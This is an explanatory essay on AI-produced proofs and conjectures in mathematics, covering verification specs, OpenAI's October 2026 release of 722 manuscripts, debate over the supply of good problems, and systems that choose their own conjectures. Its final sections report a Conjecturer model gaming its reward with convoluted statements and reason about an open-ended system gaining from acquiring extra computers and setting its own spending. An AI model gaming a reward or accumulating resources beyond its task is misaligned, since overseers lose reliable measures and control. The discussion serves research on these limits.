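Some companies used proofs long before AI made them easy to produce. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that Amazon's cloud business runs an automatic solver about a billion times a day as part of the security controls on customers' stored data. The solver handles only simple logical questions, so each answer takes little time or compute. Apple has proved that its new code for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures matches the published standards. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, verified critical parts of it and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

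All three companies have software that many people or a lot of money depend on, so a single bug can be very expensive. They can justify the cost of a proof even if most companies can't. A program that changes every week is a worse candidate because its proof may need repairs after every change.

AI reduces the human work required. Theorem had AI models translate the 1,276 statements in a textbook on program verification from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. In *lf-lean*, Theorem estimates that this would have taken people two years and nine months. The models did 97% of the work by themselves, and the rest after people had spent about two days on six very hard statements. Theorem sells verification, but its estimate would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

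AI may also raise demand for verification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. By November 2026, the number of verification startups had "skyrocketed", according to Keles. This shows that people expect verification to be profitable, but it doesn't yet show that it is.

Verifying a program, even at low cost, is worth little if nobody runs it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, but only with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified version. It describes even these projects as resource-intensive. Customers like Apple already seem to find bounded proof work worth paying for.

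### Which properties to prove

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this, but their example is a good one. The head of Anthropic's Claude Code team had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because correctness depends on what the code was supposed to do.

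Just writing down what a program or protocol should do can reveal mistakes. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* concerns cryptographic protocols that let someone prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. The company had written that one of its protocols leaked nothing, but the formal version showed only that any leak was negligible. Claude could write the proofs with little supervision, but people had to check the statements by reading the Lean and the English side by side.

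Many projects avoid part of this work by taking the property from something that already exists. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about Binder, which Android apps use to communicate with each other. The code's maintainer had put the property being proved first on a list.

| Project | Property | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | The test program never crashes on an input under 64 MB | Existing tests |
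| Apple's cryptographic code | The code matches the published algorithms | Public standards |
| Theorem's textbook translation | Each translation means the same as the original | The original text |
| Binder | Any bytes an app sends produce a valid object or an error, never a panic | The maintainer's list |

In each case, somebody had already decided what mattered, and any mistake in that decision carries over. For example, a perfect translation of a faulty program has the same faults. The list of properties to check also has no natural end, because a program that always computes the right answer can still reveal a secret key through how long it takes to run, or drain a phone's battery.

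Lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, shows how a proof can leave important behavior unchecked. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. This is a sensible requirement, but a library that left every file unchanged would also meet it, so the theorem doesn't establish that lean-zip makes files smaller.

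In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer had Claude attack a verified software library. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early. After about 19 hours and 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it had found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

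One bug was in the Lean runtime, the software every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. But a 64-bit computer counts only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again from 0. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read the whole file into them. The proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, so they could not reveal this bug.

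The other was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had stated any theorems. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory and crash. The `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file. If somebody fixed lean-zip to do the same and wrote the check down as a requirement, an AI system could probably prove that the code meets it.

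## OpenAI's October 2026 release and the supply of good problems

An AI system can verify a property of a program only after somebody has thought to state it. For centuries mathematicians have written down statements they would like to see proved, and until recently they always had far more of them than they could prove. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 of them.

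### One prompt, one agent

The same model had proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations a month earlier, in a search that took thousands of agents and cost millions of dollars. This time, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot.

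In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000 per result. But most of the attempts failed, and if a failure cost about as much as a success, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result.

The model produced at least a partial result on 372 problems, or 9% of those it attempted. The system that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried on conjectures about integer sequences had about the same success rate, but OpenAI's problems were far more prominent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted, and another 27% as solved in special cases. A kernel can confirm that a special case is true, but people have to judge whether it counts as progress on the original problem.

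About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a warning from OpenAI's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Some of the manuscripts contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, along with a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of 14 more that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Errors can spread because many of the manuscripts build on one another. For example, one 62-page manuscript concerns whether any algorithm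 can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions, and it depends on two other new results from the same release.

People supplied all the problems. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it chose them, but a company that can make 4,000 attempts hardly has to choose. It can try any well-known problem it can find and see which ones the model solves. The hard part is deciding afterwards which of the 372 results deserve a mathematician's time.

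### A quarter of the strip

Under the Riemann hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on the line with real part ½, in the middle of the vertical strip with real parts between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie somewhere in the strip. In early October the hypothesis was still open, and number theorists could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge that gets narrower farther up.

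OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the middle line, so this rules out an eighth of the strip on each side, or a quarter in all. It also means that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, x^(7/8) is 10²¹ and there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below x, so the prediction is accurate to within about 5%. Under the full hypothesis, the error would be closer to 10¹², or about one part in 18 billion.

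This was one of two results that OpenAI did not produce by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed much more than three hours of computing. A person also edited the 199-page paper for readability. The result has a Lean proof. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for misformalization. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis itself.

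About six weeks later, Claude and Alpöge had proved the hypothesis itself. The earlier theorem, which could have occupied number theorists for a generation, was now a special case of it.

### Are good problems running out?

Terence Tao has argued that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians make new ones. His argument is only about good problems. Mathematicians publish hundreds of conjectures every month, and a computer could generate millions, but very few will lead to as much new theory as Fermat's Last Theorem did.

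In a simple model, mathematicians pose 100 good problems each year and settle 2% of the open ones. The stock of open problems tends towards 5,000, because 2% of 5,000 is 100. If AI raises that share to 10%, the stock shrinks towards 1,000, and the average problem stays open for 10 years instead of 50.

In this model, the stock of unsolved problems never runs out, but it shrinks, and the problems in it have been open for less time. That is a loss if much of a problem's value comes from what people build during the decades they spend failing to solve it. However, the model wrongly treats all problems as equally hard. The ones that survived would presumably be the hardest, and some of those might still stay open long enough to prompt that kind of work.

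Some people also lose a problem they liked working on. Barnette's conjecture says that if a polyhedron has three edges meeting at every corner and an even number of sides on every face, as a cube does, then there is a route along its edges that visits each corner once and returns to the start. The release lists it as proved. Jake Boggan, quoted in Willison (2026), had worked on it on and off for 24 years. He had enjoyed the thousands of hours and felt sad "in a far-off way".

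The obvious reply to Tao is that answers raise new questions, and the release has plenty of examples. One is the problem of how many colors it takes to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. The corners of a triangle with unit sides need three. Mathematicians have known since about 1950 that seven are enough, and since 2018 that four are not. The October release includes a proof that five are not enough, which leaves the narrower question of whether the answer is six or seven.

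But the same models can work on the new questions too. The theorem about the strip gave number theorists a new problem, which was to lower the limit from 7/8 towards ½. They had about six weeks to work on it before Claude and Alpöge's proof lowered the limit to ½.

An answer can also make other work pointless. *Landau–Siegel zeros* are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of certain functions related to the zeta function. If they had existed, number theorists could have used them to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. OpenAI's model proved that there are none, and the number theorist Andrew Granville says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "it's all moot now."

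All this makes Tao's argument fairly convincing for problems that people can already state and a model can work on directly. It is weaker for questions that no one can state without a new concept, because a company can't put such a question on its list of 4,000.

Nobody has a formula for identifying good problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems sorted into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. Leech and colleagues mention another ranking, in which AI models picked the top 500 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's release contains apparent proofs for 90 of those, but the significance of that number depends on how well the models' selection matches mathematicians' judgment.

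One proposal for protecting the supply of good problems is to label some of them as requiring an analysis as well as an answer. The coloring problem would be a good candidate. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colors with an arrangement of 1,581 points that nobody can color properly with four. A computer can check this, but the check gives a reader little idea of why four colors fail.

Using the label means giving up checkable success. A kernel can confirm that five colors are not enough, but people have to judge whether an explanation is good, and they may disagree. The label is also not binding, so a company could publish the bare answer and leave the analysis to others.

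### The field that Thurston emptied

The idea that mathematicians want more than answers long predates these models. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston argued for starting with the question of how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. On this account, mathematicians aim for understanding, and proofs are one way to reach it.

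Thurston's evidence included the four-color theorem, a result about coloring maps that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston believed that few of them seriously doubted the theorem, and that they wanted a proof a person could understand.

The essay also describes Thurston's work as a young mathematician on *foliations*, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He proved major theorems so quickly that within a few years people were leaving the subject. Mathematicians advised their students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

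Thurston thought the subject still had many interesting and approachable questions. Thurston's papers were hard for outsiders to read, and they gave answers to people who wanted to understand things for themselves. They also left others fewer chances to earn credit for theorems. In later work on three-dimensional spaces, Thurston put much more effort into explaining ideas and building the background others needed. This meant publishing fewer theorems, which Thurston accepted, and the field grew.

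This is one mathematician's recollection of one field, and people may have left foliations for other reasons. But it is the closest precedent for the October release. It suggests that mathematicians can leave a field long before it runs out of questions, and that the way answers arrive can affect whether they leave.

### From a proof to a textbook

Tao described the path from a proof to general use in a talk called "Mathematics in the Age of AI", at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. As Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) summarizes it, solving a problem takes several stages:

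1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone, or a program, verifies it.
3. People explain it well enough for others to understand.
4. Other mathematicians accept the result, value it and want to use it.
5. The result becomes standard and enters the textbooks.

Tao thinks AI is already good at the first two stages and that the trouble starts at the third. Even the people who wrote the prompts may not understand a 100,000-line proof. A result that nobody understands is unlikely to reach the fourth stage, because people take up work when they know the story behind it, including what its author tried and what failed. Mathematicians used to present results without explaining how they found them, which Tao says worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

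The October release shows very little of how the model reached its results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of them. For the rest, readers have the finished manuscript and perhaps a Lean file, but no record of the approaches that failed.

The kernel checks the proof in the second of the five stages, so a system that stops once the kernel accepts its proof leaves three stages undone. None of those three has a test that a program could run. The fifth hardly has an end, since mathematicians keep rewriting the standard account of a subject for as long as they teach it.

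Explaining all 722 manuscripts would take about 28 person-years if a specialist needed two weeks to digest each one. A profession with thousands of members could manage that, but only a few people may be qualified to read any given manuscript, and they would have to be willing to spend their time on it.

### A three-page proof

Some of the results drew strong interest. Landau–Siegel zeros had frustrated number theorists for decades, and within weeks of the release they were posting simpler and simpler versions of the proof that none exist. Ben Green of the University of Oxford developed one in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called Green's version particularly elegant.

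Others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine the proof further. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge student who had solved Erdős problems with chatbots, wanted it to rely on more elementary tools, and this change shortened it to three pages.

Quanta Magazine describes a new competition to find the simplest proof rather than the first. It has no definite end, because somebody may always find a simpler argument, and "simpler" can mean shorter, more elementary or easier to remember. Mathematicians have always simplified each other's proofs, but with AI they can do in a month what might once have taken years.

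AI also helps people read the originals. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. Kerr asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details alone, and asks it more questions when stuck, as one might ask a human author.

So an incomprehensible proof can later be made understandable, which is the best reply to the fear that AI will fill mathematics with theorems nobody understands. But this has been tested on an unusually favorable case. The result was famous, experts had unknowingly spent years preparing for it, and a short proof turned out to exist. Nobody can promise a three-page version of every manuscript in the release. Scientific American, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians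 to need months to tell which proofs contain important new ideas and which mostly recombine old techniques.

Granville had tried for years to prove that the zeros don't exist, and found it "quite emotional" to see it done, in some ways more so than the larger result about the strip.

### Using a theorem without understanding it

Mathematics also has users who never read proofs. An engineer needs a formula to be right, and a company can run an algorithm without knowing why it works. A correct theorem is useful to them even if no mathematician understands it.

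The release contains many results of this kind on paper, including faster algorithms for well-known problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. An algorithm that is faster in theory may still be slower on every input anyone will use, because the saving appears only at enormous sizes. The practical value of each one therefore needs separate testing.

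Leech and colleagues say the theorem about the strip is true and important but has no practical use. It removes the need for randomness in certain algorithms, such as one for testing whether a number is prime. The usual version of that test uses a randomly chosen number, and a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. After 20 independent rounds, the chance that a composite number has passed them all is less than one in a trillion, so few users would pay to eliminate that risk.

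Tao doubts that applications can skip the later stages. He says engineers and physicists get theorems from textbooks rather than recent journals, so the most valuable applications come only after mathematicians have digested a subject. He adds that much of AI's success in mathematics comes from the definitions and theories that people spent centuries organizing.

This is probably right about theories, but less so about single answers. A chemist needs a textbook to learn group theory, but not to run a better sorting program. AI might also change the habit Tao describes, since a model could search the 722 manuscripts for an engineer. It would still have to recognize that a theorem about one thing solves a problem about another, and clear exposition makes that easier for both models and people.

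### What mathematicians asked for

OpenAI gave mathematicians notice of the release on 21 September, when it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not give the proofs. The group in the title, known as AGMAI, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board and they decided to set up an independent one instead. Another member, Martin Hairer, explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members take no money for the work and have accepted no limits on what they may say in public, beyond ordinary confidentiality.

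AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It begins *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group fears a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. The rest of its advice is for companies that run such tests anyway, and OpenAI followed some of it.

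| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used a private model, and says such testing remains important |
| Put results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and is looking at alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published ten summaries and an average amount of computing |
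| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Published complete Lean proofs for about 42% of results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total attempted, about 4,000 |
| Pay for work on human understanding, and let mathematicians direct it | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

The recommendation about failures is especially useful because, without the figure of 4,000, readers might have assumed that the model could solve most of what it tried. But a count of attempts gives less information than the group wanted, since it doesn't show which unsolved problems were as hard as the solved ones.

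The Association for Human Mathematics calls the release "a demonstration of power" in its *Statements* (2026) and denies that it advances mathematics. The association says, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," and urges them to stop working with OpenAI.

Mathematicians did pose the problems, and publishing an open problem is normally an invitation to solve it. They did not ask for hundreds of answers in one evening from a model they can't use, and the association and AGMAI agree on this. But once OpenAI had the proofs, withholding them would have been worse, because people like Boggan would have kept working for years on problems that a company had already solved. AGMAI's own first principle is that companies with significant results should release them as soon as they responsibly can. The claim that the release does not advance mathematics is also hard to reconcile with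 what number theorists did with the Landau–Siegel proof.

Younger mathematicians may have the most at stake. Thurston's field emptied partly because students heard that little would be left for them to do. If that happened across mathematics, there would be fewer people to explain the manuscripts and think of the next good problems.

Departments have started to discuss what to ask of those who stay. Mathematicians applying for jobs usually submit a research statement describing the questions they plan to work on over the next few years. After a meeting at Harvard, 32 mathematicians suggested in a report that departments might accept statements without future plans, because research is changing too fast for anyone to write such plans.

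## Systems that choose their own conjectures

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have built programs that choose their own research questions. Nearly all the statements such a program can generate are dull, so it needs an *interestingness measure*, a score meant to predict which concepts, conjectures or theorems mathematicians will value.

### Three early programs

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM started with simple ideas about sets and had no theorem to prove. It kept a list of possible tasks and worked on whichever it rated most interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that AM relied on 243 hand-picked rules of thumb. It couldn't invent new rules to suit the areas of mathematics it reached, and Lenat came to see this as its main limitation.

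HR, a program from around 2000, builds new concepts out of old ones with a small set of rules and scores each result. One of its measures, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept, so a four-step concept scores ¼. Another depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, by HR's creators Colton, Bundy and Walsh, surveys five discovery programs to find common ideas of interestingness.

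Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti in the mid-1980s to make conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The program compared numerical properties of the graphs in its database and proposed inequalities that held for every graph there. In *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, DeLaVina quotes Fajtlowicz's remark that more than half of the program consisted of ways to delete conjectures that were true but trivial or uninteresting. For example, Graffiti dropped a conjecture about graphs without triangles if the same inequality held for all graphs. Fajtlowicz then chose which of the remaining conjectures to announce. By 2004 Graffiti's conjectures had inspired about 80 papers, some by well-known mathematicians, including Erdős.

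A later version of Graffiti used a stricter test. It kept a conjecture only if the conjecture was true of every stored graph and, for at least one graph, gave a better estimate than any other stored conjecture. The program could therefore never store more conjectures than graphs. Once its conjectures gave the exact value for every stored graph, no new one could improve on them, so the program could stop.

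Larson and Van Cleemput rebuilt this version in *Automated Conjecturing I* and applied it to the *domination number*, the smallest number of points in a graph such that every other point has a line to at least one of them. The program ended with four graphs and one conjecture, that the domination number is at most the largest number of lines with no endpoints in common. The two numbers were equal for all four graphs, so the program stopped.

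Mathematicians already knew that theorem. Larson and Van Cleemput removed the second quantity from those the program could use and ran it again, and it made three new conjectures. A colleague refuted one of them with a 24-point graph. When they added that graph and reran the program, it made 14 more. A program that makes conjectures can thus have a natural stopping point, at least when people choose the quantity it studies. In this case, people also restarted it each time.

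### How FERMAT learns what to look for

AM, HR and Graffiti all used measures that people had written. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead had a computer search for a good measure. They first built FERMAT, an environment where a program develops a small mathematical theory one action at a time. Nine kinds of action make a new definition from existing ones. Four make a conjecture, for example that one definition implies another. Two more have an automatic prover try to prove or disprove a conjecture.

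For example, the program can get from multiplication to prime numbers. The action Exists turns "x times z is y" into "there is some z for which x times z is y", which means x divides y. Size then counts how many divisors a number has. Compose and Specialize can then pick out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. At every step the program could take many other actions, most of them pointless, and the interestingness measure guides its choice.

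Each measure is a short computer program that gives a score to a definition, conjecture or theorem. The search for a good one, called EvoAbstract, repeats these steps:

1. A language model reads some of the best measures so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new measure guides FERMAT through 16 short runs.
3. The measure earns a point whenever a run reaches an idea on a list that people compiled in advance. For number theory the list has 180 ideas, all from an introductory textbook.
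4. Every eighth round, a language model picks out useful pieces of code from the best measures and saves them in a library for later ones.

After 64 rounds, the best measures did much better than the hand-written ones. The table gives the average number of listed ideas found per run, for two starting points in number theory and one in a number system with 27 elements.

| Measure | Zero and "next number" | Basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
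|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolved, without the code library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved, with the code library | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Most of the gain came from the repeated rewriting. The library helped slightly from one starting point and hurt from the other two, though these results are averages of only four attempts. Even the best score was about 13% of the textbook list. The evolved measures also rated equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

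A more basic limitation is that a concept missing from the list gets no credit, even if mathematicians would find it fascinating, so the search rewards measures that rediscover textbook concepts. Rediscovery is a common test because people can recognize success. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) also uses it, for a system that poses its own questions and rediscovers homology, a way of counting the holes in a shape.

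### Moonshine's conjecture about neural networks

*Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes an agent meant to produce new conjectures. Chen and Jiang gave the agent the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. The problem is, roughly, whether a map built from polynomials can send two points to the same place if it never flattens any small region. The agent posed the same question about a simple kind of neural network and didn't try to solve the original.

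The network takes in n numbers and puts out n numbers. Each of its N hidden units combines the inputs and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The network's *Jacobian determinant* at a point measures how much the network stretches a small region there, and is positive if the network neither flattens the region nor mirrors it. Moonshine's Neural Jacobian Conjecture is that if the determinant is positive everywhere, no two inputs give the same output.

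With one input and one output, this holds because a curve that always rises never returns to the same height. With two inputs and two outputs, the same reasoning can fail for other maps. The map sending (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) always has a positive determinant, but it gives the same output whenever y increases by 2π. The conjecture is that the networks' special structure rules this out.

The case N = n is easy. For N = n + 1, Moonshine found two proofs, each with a different language model, and a third came from an interactive session with ChatGPT. If two different inputs gave the same output, their hidden values would have to lie on a line in one particular direction. Along that line, a certain function would have to return to an earlier value, which is impossible because it always rises or always falls. With two or more extra hidden units, the line becomes a plane or something larger,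 and the argument fails. Chen and Jiang leave those cases open.

The proved cases are weak evidence for the rest. A network with enough hidden units can closely approximate the map above, including its slopes, on any bounded region. It can therefore have a positive determinant throughout that region and still give the same output for two different inputs. If the conjecture is true, the determinant of every such network must drop to zero or below somewhere farther out, and the proofs for small N give no reason to expect this.

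Moonshine produced a precise question that people can work on. Chen and Jiang call it mathematically meaningful, but they built the agent and chose the example, and they report no ratings by other mathematicians.

### Conjectures from how theorems build on each other

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) collected ratings in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*. Their agent starts from a research paper and follows its citations to earlier and later work. It records the theorems it finds and notes how each one changes those it builds on, for instance by weakening a condition or covering a wider setting. It then looks for a natural next step. A second agent used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the same budget, but could organize its search in any way.

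One of the papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. On each turn, a player takes any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The player to move loses against good play from the positions (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and so on. The paper proves that if you relabel finitely many positions as wins or losses, the pattern of losing positions eventually looks the same as before, apart from a shift by a whole number.

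Both agents asked whether this also held for a wider family of games and found that whole-number shifts failed. The second agent went back to the original game and proposed a narrower refinement. The first followed citations to a 2009 paper that used fractional shifts, and proposed a formula intended to cover every finite relabeling of every game in the family.

Three language models compared the two agents' conjectures for each of 30 papers. In the 90 comparisons, they picked the first agent's conjecture 50 times and the second's 29 times, with 11 ties. But the three judgments for each paper are not independent, and if each paper counts only once, the difference could easily be due to chance. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures for those 12 without knowing which agent had produced which, and preferred the first agent's for 8 of them.

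The judges found the first agent's conjectures more significant and ambitious but less plausible. The lower plausibility is a drawback, because a sweeping claim is easy to make if it doesn't have to be true. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures, and Kambhamettu and colleagues say experts should review them before anyone spends research time on them.

A proof assistant gives little help in choosing among conjectures. Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, tested 20 generated conjectures in Lean. All 20 compiled, and standard tools neither found any of them in Mathlib nor proved any automatically, so these tests gave no basis for preferring one to another.

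### Predicting what mathematicians single out

Language models are convenient judges, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that their opinions of what is interesting in mathematics diverge from people's. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, therefore tested measures against choices that mathematicians had already made in Mathlib. Gangloff used three kinds of choice:

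- *Marked* theorems are the 3,205 that contributors list as main results in a file's documentation.
- *Listed* theorems appear on one of four lists that people maintain alongside Mathlib, such as a list of 100 famous theorems.
- *Named* theorems are the 1,684 whose documentation calls them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

Gangloff's measure is a weighted sum of features that a computer can calculate once a theorem has a proof. These include the lengths of the statement and the proof, and the length of the chain of earlier results that the proof depends on. The weights are fitted statistically to part of the library and tested on the rest.

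The test score is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out above a randomly chosen one that they did not. Suppose a measure gives two singled-out theorems scores of 8 and 5, and three ordinary ones 6, 3 and 1. Of the six pairs of one singled-out and one ordinary theorem, only 5 against 6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

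| Ranking by | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features known once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model that reads the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| The features and the language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the language model was also given the proof, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on the lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to what it had learned about which results people teach and survey. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might do better. Adding information about how often later proofs used a theorem barely improved the features' performance.

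The three groups of people also valued much the same things. Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights and measured how much of each group's signal it kept, counting only the AUROC above 0.5. For marked theorems, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the group's own weights 0.783, so the shared weights kept 0.258/0.283, or 91%, of the signal. They kept 99% for the lists and 98% for the names. In general, the shared weights give higher scores to short statements with long proofs that rest on a deep chain of results from several areas. Separate weights for algebra, analysis and the other areas of Mathlib did no better.

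These results are good for such simple features, but people would still have to read the output. With an AUROC of 0.78, a main result ranked with 99 ordinary theorems would have about 20 of them above it on average.

The measure is also least useful before a conjecture is proved, when a system that chooses its own conjectures most needs it, because the features of the proof are missing. When Gangloff used only features of the statement to predict which theorems from 20,144 research papers their authors would put in the introductions, the AUROC was 0.529. New definitions were also hard to judge, because people value a definition for what it later makes possible. For definitions, features known in advance reached an AUROC of 0.609, while later use reached 0.677.

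The measure ranked theorems that curators later added to the Mathlib lists well above most others, but those additions were mostly established classics. Even a perfect score would show only that the measure agreed with past choices, which is little evidence that it could recognize a theorem that might change what mathematicians care about.

### Work with no last step

A system that looks for interesting conjectures can always look for another, so its work is open-ended even if a kernel checks every proof it produces.

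The system doesn't have to be an unlimited optimizer, because each run can have fixed limits even if the research has no end point. In FERMAT, the runs that test a finished measure last 60 seconds each. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave each of their agents $7, 150 steps and 60 minutes, and told it to finish when it had used 85% of any of these limits.

People can also limit the subject. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that repeatedly revise a conjecture and look for arguments that partly support or refute it. Before the agents start, the system fixes the main mathematical object, the assumptions they may use and their sources, and the agents can't change these later. The loop stops if its budget runs out.

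The system's objective also matters. Suppose it has an hour to find the most interesting conjecture it can, and nothing after that hour affects its score. More computers may help it during the hour, but it gains nothing by arranging to have them next week. A system that maximizes the total interest of all the conjectures it will ever make would gain from having them next week too, because more computers always mean more conjectures.

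Such a system would be harder to restrain than the one in the Riemann hypothesis thought experiment. There, each round of checking gained the agent less than the one before, so a penalty of a millionth of a unit per machine-hour soon stopped it. Now suppose that every conjecture adds 0.01 to the score and takes 5,000 machine-hours to find. The same penalty subtracts 0.005, leaving a net gain of 0.005 per conjecture. The system would keep going unless each conjecture began to take more than 10,000 machine-hours to find, or someone capped the total.

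Total spending depends on the number of rounds as well as the cap on each one. A thousand $7 rounds a day cost $7,000 a day, and somebody has to decide whether to pay for the next day's rounds. If the system makes that decision itself, the cap on each round does little to limit total spending.

### Gaming the measure

Capping the work doesn't ensure that its results are good. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies two language models that train each other. The Conjecturer writes problems in Lean, and the Solver tries each one eight times. The Conjecturer's reward is highest for problems the Solver rarely solves. It is 7/8 if one try succeeds, but 0 if none does.

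The Conjecturer's reward was supposed to produce problems just beyond the Solver's ability. But over a long run, the Conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted statements, more than 80% of which had conclusions of the form "this or that". These statements were hard enough to earn the reward but taught the Solver little of use. Lean checked every solution correctly, but the reward was a poor measure of a problem's quality.

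Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved target. People read the problems from a long test run and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark down the flaws they found. The Guide didn't change during training. With its help, the Conjecturer kept producing useful problems for about 200 rounds, so a fixed measure can stay useful for a long time.

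The Solver kept solving more of the 3,323 target problems, which showed that the system was still working. A system that chooses its own conjectures without a target has no such independent check. If its scores rise, its conjectures may be improving, or it may only be getting better at producing conjectures that score well.

Gangloff's features look easy to exploit in this way. A system could make a dull theorem score higher by proving it with a long chain of unnecessary results from several areas, and the kernel would still accept the proof. The mathematicians who chose the main results in Mathlib weren't trying to score well on Gangloff's measure, so we can't tell from their choices how it would perform if a system were.

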